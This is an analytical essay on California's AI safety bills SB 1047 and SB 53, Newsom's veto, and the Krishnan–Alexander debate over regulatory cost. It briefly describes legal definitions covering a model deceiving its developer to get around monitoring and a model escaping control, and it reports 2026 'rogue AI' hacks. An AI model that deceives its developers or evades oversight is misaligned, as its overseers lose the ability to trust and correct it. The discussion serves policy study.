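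Supporters replied that developers could already be sued for negligence. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, told 80,000 Hours that software companies wrongly generalise from a few statutory exemptions, and that the common law does not excuse a harm because a computer caused it. Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, applying negligence law to developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. He notes that because so little regulation applies before harm occurs, negligence law is for now the main control on how companies develop and release them.

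If that is right, developers already faced the risk of a ruinous lawsuit without SB 1047, but the bill would have made some cases easier to bring. A victim suing for negligence may have to persuade a court that the developer had a duty to guard against a stranger's criminal use of its model. The bill stated that duty explicitly and would have required developers to write the plans and test records that a court would use to judge them.

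LawAI, by contrast, criticised an early draft as too lenient, because it held developers liable only if they skipped the precautions listed in the statute. It argued that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so lawmakers should not assume that the listed precautions are enough. A developer that must pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to keep looking for better precautions. Under a standard of care, a developer that has done everything reasonable pays nothing, and the victims bear the loss. The argument is good for harms a company can afford to pay for. But no company can pay more than it has, so for the largest disasters liability cannot replace duties to prevent them.

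Open-weight models were the hardest case. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) covers the exchange between the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Wiener. Li objected that the bill would harm open development, and Wiener pointed to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the limits on the shutdown duty. Those changes helped, but they did not cover the most likely problem. Suppose a developer spends $150 million on computing power to train an open-weight model, and a stranger spends $2,000 to remove its safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital network. On the supporters' reading, the developer is still responsible for the modified model. The Attorney General would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by never testing what cheap fine-tuning could do, and that this failure materially enabled the harm. The penalty for a first violation could then reach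 $15 million, plus damages. If the stranger had instead used 4 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $28 million, the stranger would have been responsible for the modified model.

Mowshowitz accepts that result. He argues that if a company cannot release a model's weights without carelessly risking a catastrophe, it should not release them, and that existing law already gives it good reason not to. His position is consistent, but it means the bill could have stopped some open releases. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and fix flaws as they are found. An open-weight developer has to guard against misuse and fix flaws before release, so a duty of care would become a greater burden on open models as they became more capable. The startups and academics who build on those models would have shared that burden, even though the bill placed no duties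 on them.

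## The veto, Krishnan's alternative and the dispute over cost

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models it covered. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The message does not mention open-weight models or the standard of care, although opponents had spent months attacking the bill on both.

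These two complaints would lead to different laws. If small models may be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to cover more models. If the danger depends on where a model is used, the state should write rules for hospitals, banks and power companies rather than for model developers. A legislator who acted on both complaints could end up regulating far more than SB 1047 would have.

In his veto-day essay on Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan concludes that Newsom was not afraid of acting too early, but objected to rules aimed at what models can do instead of how people use them. That is a fair summary, and the two men agree that rules should focus on use. But Krishnan quotes Newsom's warning that smaller models may also be dangerous without considering that it does not support lighter rules.

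Krishnan and Newsom disagree more sharply about timing. Krishnan thought preemptive rules required both a rough forecast of what bigger models will do and a belief that developers are hiding serious dangers. Newsom wanted safety protocols and "proactive guardrails" before any catastrophe, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing, provided the law rested on evidence. In the previous 30 days he had signed 17 bills on generative AI, including measures on deepfakes and watermarking. Krishnan called that approach "perfectly sufficient" as long as the evidence on the graver dangers stayed confusing, whereas Newsom promised more legislation.

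The overlap between Krishnan's and Newsom's arguments is not evidence that Krishnan influenced the veto. His essay responds to Newsom's message, and nothing connects his earlier posts to the governor's decision.

Mowshowitz thought Newsom had it backwards, arguing that if developers may build unsafe systems, the state can only restrict how people use them and has no way to enforce those restrictions. The same objection applies to Krishnan's preference for rules on use.

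### Krishnan's three principles

Krishnan's own proposal starts from the goal of human flourishing and offers three principles for reaching it. Lawmakers should address the problems people actually have when they use AI, especially in high-risk settings. They should build the public capacity to understand the technology. And "most importantly", they should restrict as little as possible.

He thinks existing law already covers much of what goes wrong for users, but he accepts more specific rules where the stakes are high, as in his example of the nuclear reactor. However, the rules on use that he prefers can be very burdensome. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is an example. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the act requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions to assess it every year for discrimination,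 notify the people affected and let them appeal. He complains that this burdens small businesses and nonprofits, while a rule on training burdens a handful of enormous companies. Krishnan also cites Colorado as an example of regulation slowing the use of AI.

Krishnan's principle about understanding AI goes beyond safety tests. He wants government to study how good the technology is, whether it could file people's taxes and how it might cut red tape, as well as what harm it does. This is probably his best idea. An agency that counts only accidents will tend to recommend more rules, because nobody reports the benefits that rules delay, such as a new cure.

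Krishnan's case for restricting as little as possible relies on the market. A year after the veto, he argued in *The AI vibe shift* that people make technology safe as they build it, because nobody would drive a car that blew up every so often. This argument works for faults that customers notice, but less well for harm to strangers, since a buyer may be content with a fast car that is dangerous only to pedestrians.

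### SB 53 under those principles

Newsom signed California's next attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Senator Scott Wiener had rebuilt the bill that July around the recommendations of a working group that Newsom convened after the veto, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of SB 53.

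Krishnan has not applied his principles to the law, so the last column below is an inference from what he wrote in 2024. The provisions come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law's text.

| Provision | What it requires | How it fits Krishnan's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million | Conflicts with his wish to ignore model size, but spares smaller firms most of the work |
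| Safety framework | Large developers publish a plan for catastrophic risks, follow it and review it yearly | A moderate restriction, since developers write the plan themselves |
| Transparency report | Developers state a new model's intended uses and any limits on use; large ones add the results of risk assessments | Gives users and the public some information at little cost, since a developer's usual model documentation can count |
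| Internal use | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months | Adds to public knowledge, but is the sort of routine paperwork he dislikes |
| Incident reports | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Measures harm, but not benefits |
| Whistleblowers | Developers may not retaliate against certain safety staff; large ones need an anonymous reporting channel | Helps outsiders learn about hidden dangers |
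| Yearly reviews | State bodies publish anonymised totals of reports and recommend updates to the law's definitions | Close to his wish for lawmakers to learn as they go |
| CalCompute | A temporary group plans a public computing cluster, if the legislature funds it | Builds public capacity, though not specifically for measuring AI |
| Penalties | Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation by a large developer | Light for companies of this size |

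The law does best on minimal restriction. It has no ban on risky releases, no shutdown requirement and no general duty of reasonable care. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the July 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The final law does not require them. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The main new burden is that a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own plan, which gives it some reason to promise less.

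SB 53 does little about high-risk uses. It places no new duties on a hospital that buys a diagnostic model or an engineer who uses a model to design a reactor. It also keeps the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised and defers rules for small models, which the legislature found may need "additional legislation" in the future. Newsom was apparently willing to regulate models by size when the law mostly required disclosure.

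The law has a bigger gap on measurement than the table suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the escape of a model's weights even if no one was injured, as long as it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

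The gap became important within a year. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake. A hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can easily fall outside the definition. Krishnan's principles conflict here, because a state that wants good evidence about AI has to make developers report near misses, and each such requirement adds to their compliance work.

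The whistleblower clause has a similar limit, protecting only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

Krishnan has no known comment on SB 53, the RAISE Act in New York or SB 315 in Illinois. He complains in *Governing AGI* of "crude thresholds and onerous paperwork" in early American AI policy, but names none of the three. His late 2025 reply to Alexander discusses laws in Colorado, Washington and Utah and a California law on training data, but not SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even though Alexander's essay largely defends such laws. He says in the reply that regulation can help with transparency, whistleblower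 protection and testing before release, though he also admitted that he wasn't sure what employees would blow the whistle on. SB 53 contains some version of all three measures, so he may well have found parts of it tolerable.

### More laws after the veto

On the day of the veto, Krishnan predicted that unless AI imploded as a field, more regulation would follow, "better crafted ones, perhaps specific ones, but more nonetheless". This was a fairly safe prediction, given how many bills Newsom had just signed. He was right that there would be more, as California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

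New York and Illinois then passed laws built, like California's, around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Krishnan would presumably object to auditors overseeing developers, although an audit could supply some of the evidence he wants.

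Federal rules, by contrast, stayed mostly voluntary. *The AI vibe shift* says that much of the proposed regulatory authority was never created, which was largely true at the federal level. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary 30-day testing programme for frontier models before release. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing.

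California moved the other way that autumn. Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already asked the state in August to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards. On 18 September, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) says it asked for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The recommendations are not yet law, but they concern how companies build and control models, so any resulting rules are unlikely to be the use-based regulation Krishnan hoped for.

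### The argument with Scott Alexander

Krishnan gave his fullest account of the costs of regulation in an argument with Alexander, who had defended SB 1047. In late November 2025, Alexander published an essay answering the claim that safety rules would make America lose an AI race with China. Krishnan replied around the start of December.

His estimate starts with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities. He put their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. He guessed that training a model like GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for future demands such as outside audits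 and chips that report their location. He calculated that these costs would shrink an American lead of 10 to 1 in computing power to about 9.8 to 1.

The percentage depends on the size of the training run. For a model at SB 1047's $100 million threshold, $25 million of testing would add 25% to the compute cost. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by requiring risk assessments only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though for a company just above that threshold the same tests would still cost 5% of annual revenue.

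Krishnan objected on different grounds, arguing in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that safety work can't be separated from the rest of a company's work, and that everyone moves more slowly when more people have to coordinate. His example is Facebook's legal department, which he puts at about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 people. He says this 2.5% of the staff strains the business by far more than 2.5%, but concedes that it may also prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

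Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that adding "coordination friction" to his estimate would count the same cost twice, because he had already multiplied the estimate by ten to cover complexity and delay. Krishnan answered that he was "quite happy to accept 1-2%" as a reasonable insider view of the extra cost. But he said Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while he himself saw it as "a structural limit on velocity", which might do much more damage.

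Alexander is right on the narrow point that his figure included delay. But a small budget item can still cause a large delay. If a lab produces a new experimental version of its model every 20 days and a safety review adds two days to each, the lab produces about 9% fewer versions a year, even if the reviewers account for only 1% of its spending. If the review happens only before four public releases a year, it adds eight days, or about 2% of the year. SB 53 is closer to the second case, because its main deadlines fall at release and every three months. A developer's framework must also cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, which could slow some work before release.

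Neither Alexander nor Krishnan measured any of this. Alexander relied on what unnamed lab employees told him, and the size of Facebook's legal department doesn't show how much legal work delays its products. Krishnan also suspected that talented young researchers would avoid labs with a lot of compliance work. One reader replied that many of the strong researchers they knew had moved to Anthropic.

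Krishnan then tried to show how much the answer depends on assumptions. He picked five uncertain factors, such as how fast AI improves, how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon China catches up. He divided each into four levels, which gives 4^5, or 1,024, possible worlds, and asked Claude to choose the probabilities and simulate the results. Alexander noted that the result was only about 1.5% against regulation, and asked whether the simulation treated a slight slowdown as being as bad as human extinction. Krishnan had already said he wasn't claiming the simulation was accurate. Since Claude chose the probabilities, the exercise mostly shows that different assumptions lead to different answers, which is all he needed to counter the claim that safety rules are nearly free.

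Alexander's better argument was about rare disasters. He tentatively agreed that in most possible futures regulation does nothing or does some harm. But in a few it might prevent extinction or something nearly as bad, so giving up regulation for a 1 or 2% gain in speed was "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". Krishnan accepted this for some of those futures, but he doubted that the rules safety advocates were asking for would make such a disaster much less likely.

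That is a good reply, because the size of a disaster doesn't justify a rule that would not prevent it. It is strongest against SB 53, which requires a developer to report dangerous test results but gives the state no power to stop the release. It is weaker against SB 1047, which was meant to stop unreasonably risky releases by banning them. If weak rules do too little, they could be strengthened instead of dropped, but Krishnan's preference for minimal restriction rules that out in advance.

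The two also drew opposite lessons from aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Alexander thought it showed that governments overreact after a catastrophe, so modest rules now could prevent harsher ones later, while Krishnan thought it showed that rules only ever expand. Newsom's order of September 2026 partly supports both views. California asked for more within nine months of SB 53 taking effect, as Krishnan would have expected, but after real incidents that the modest law did not cover.
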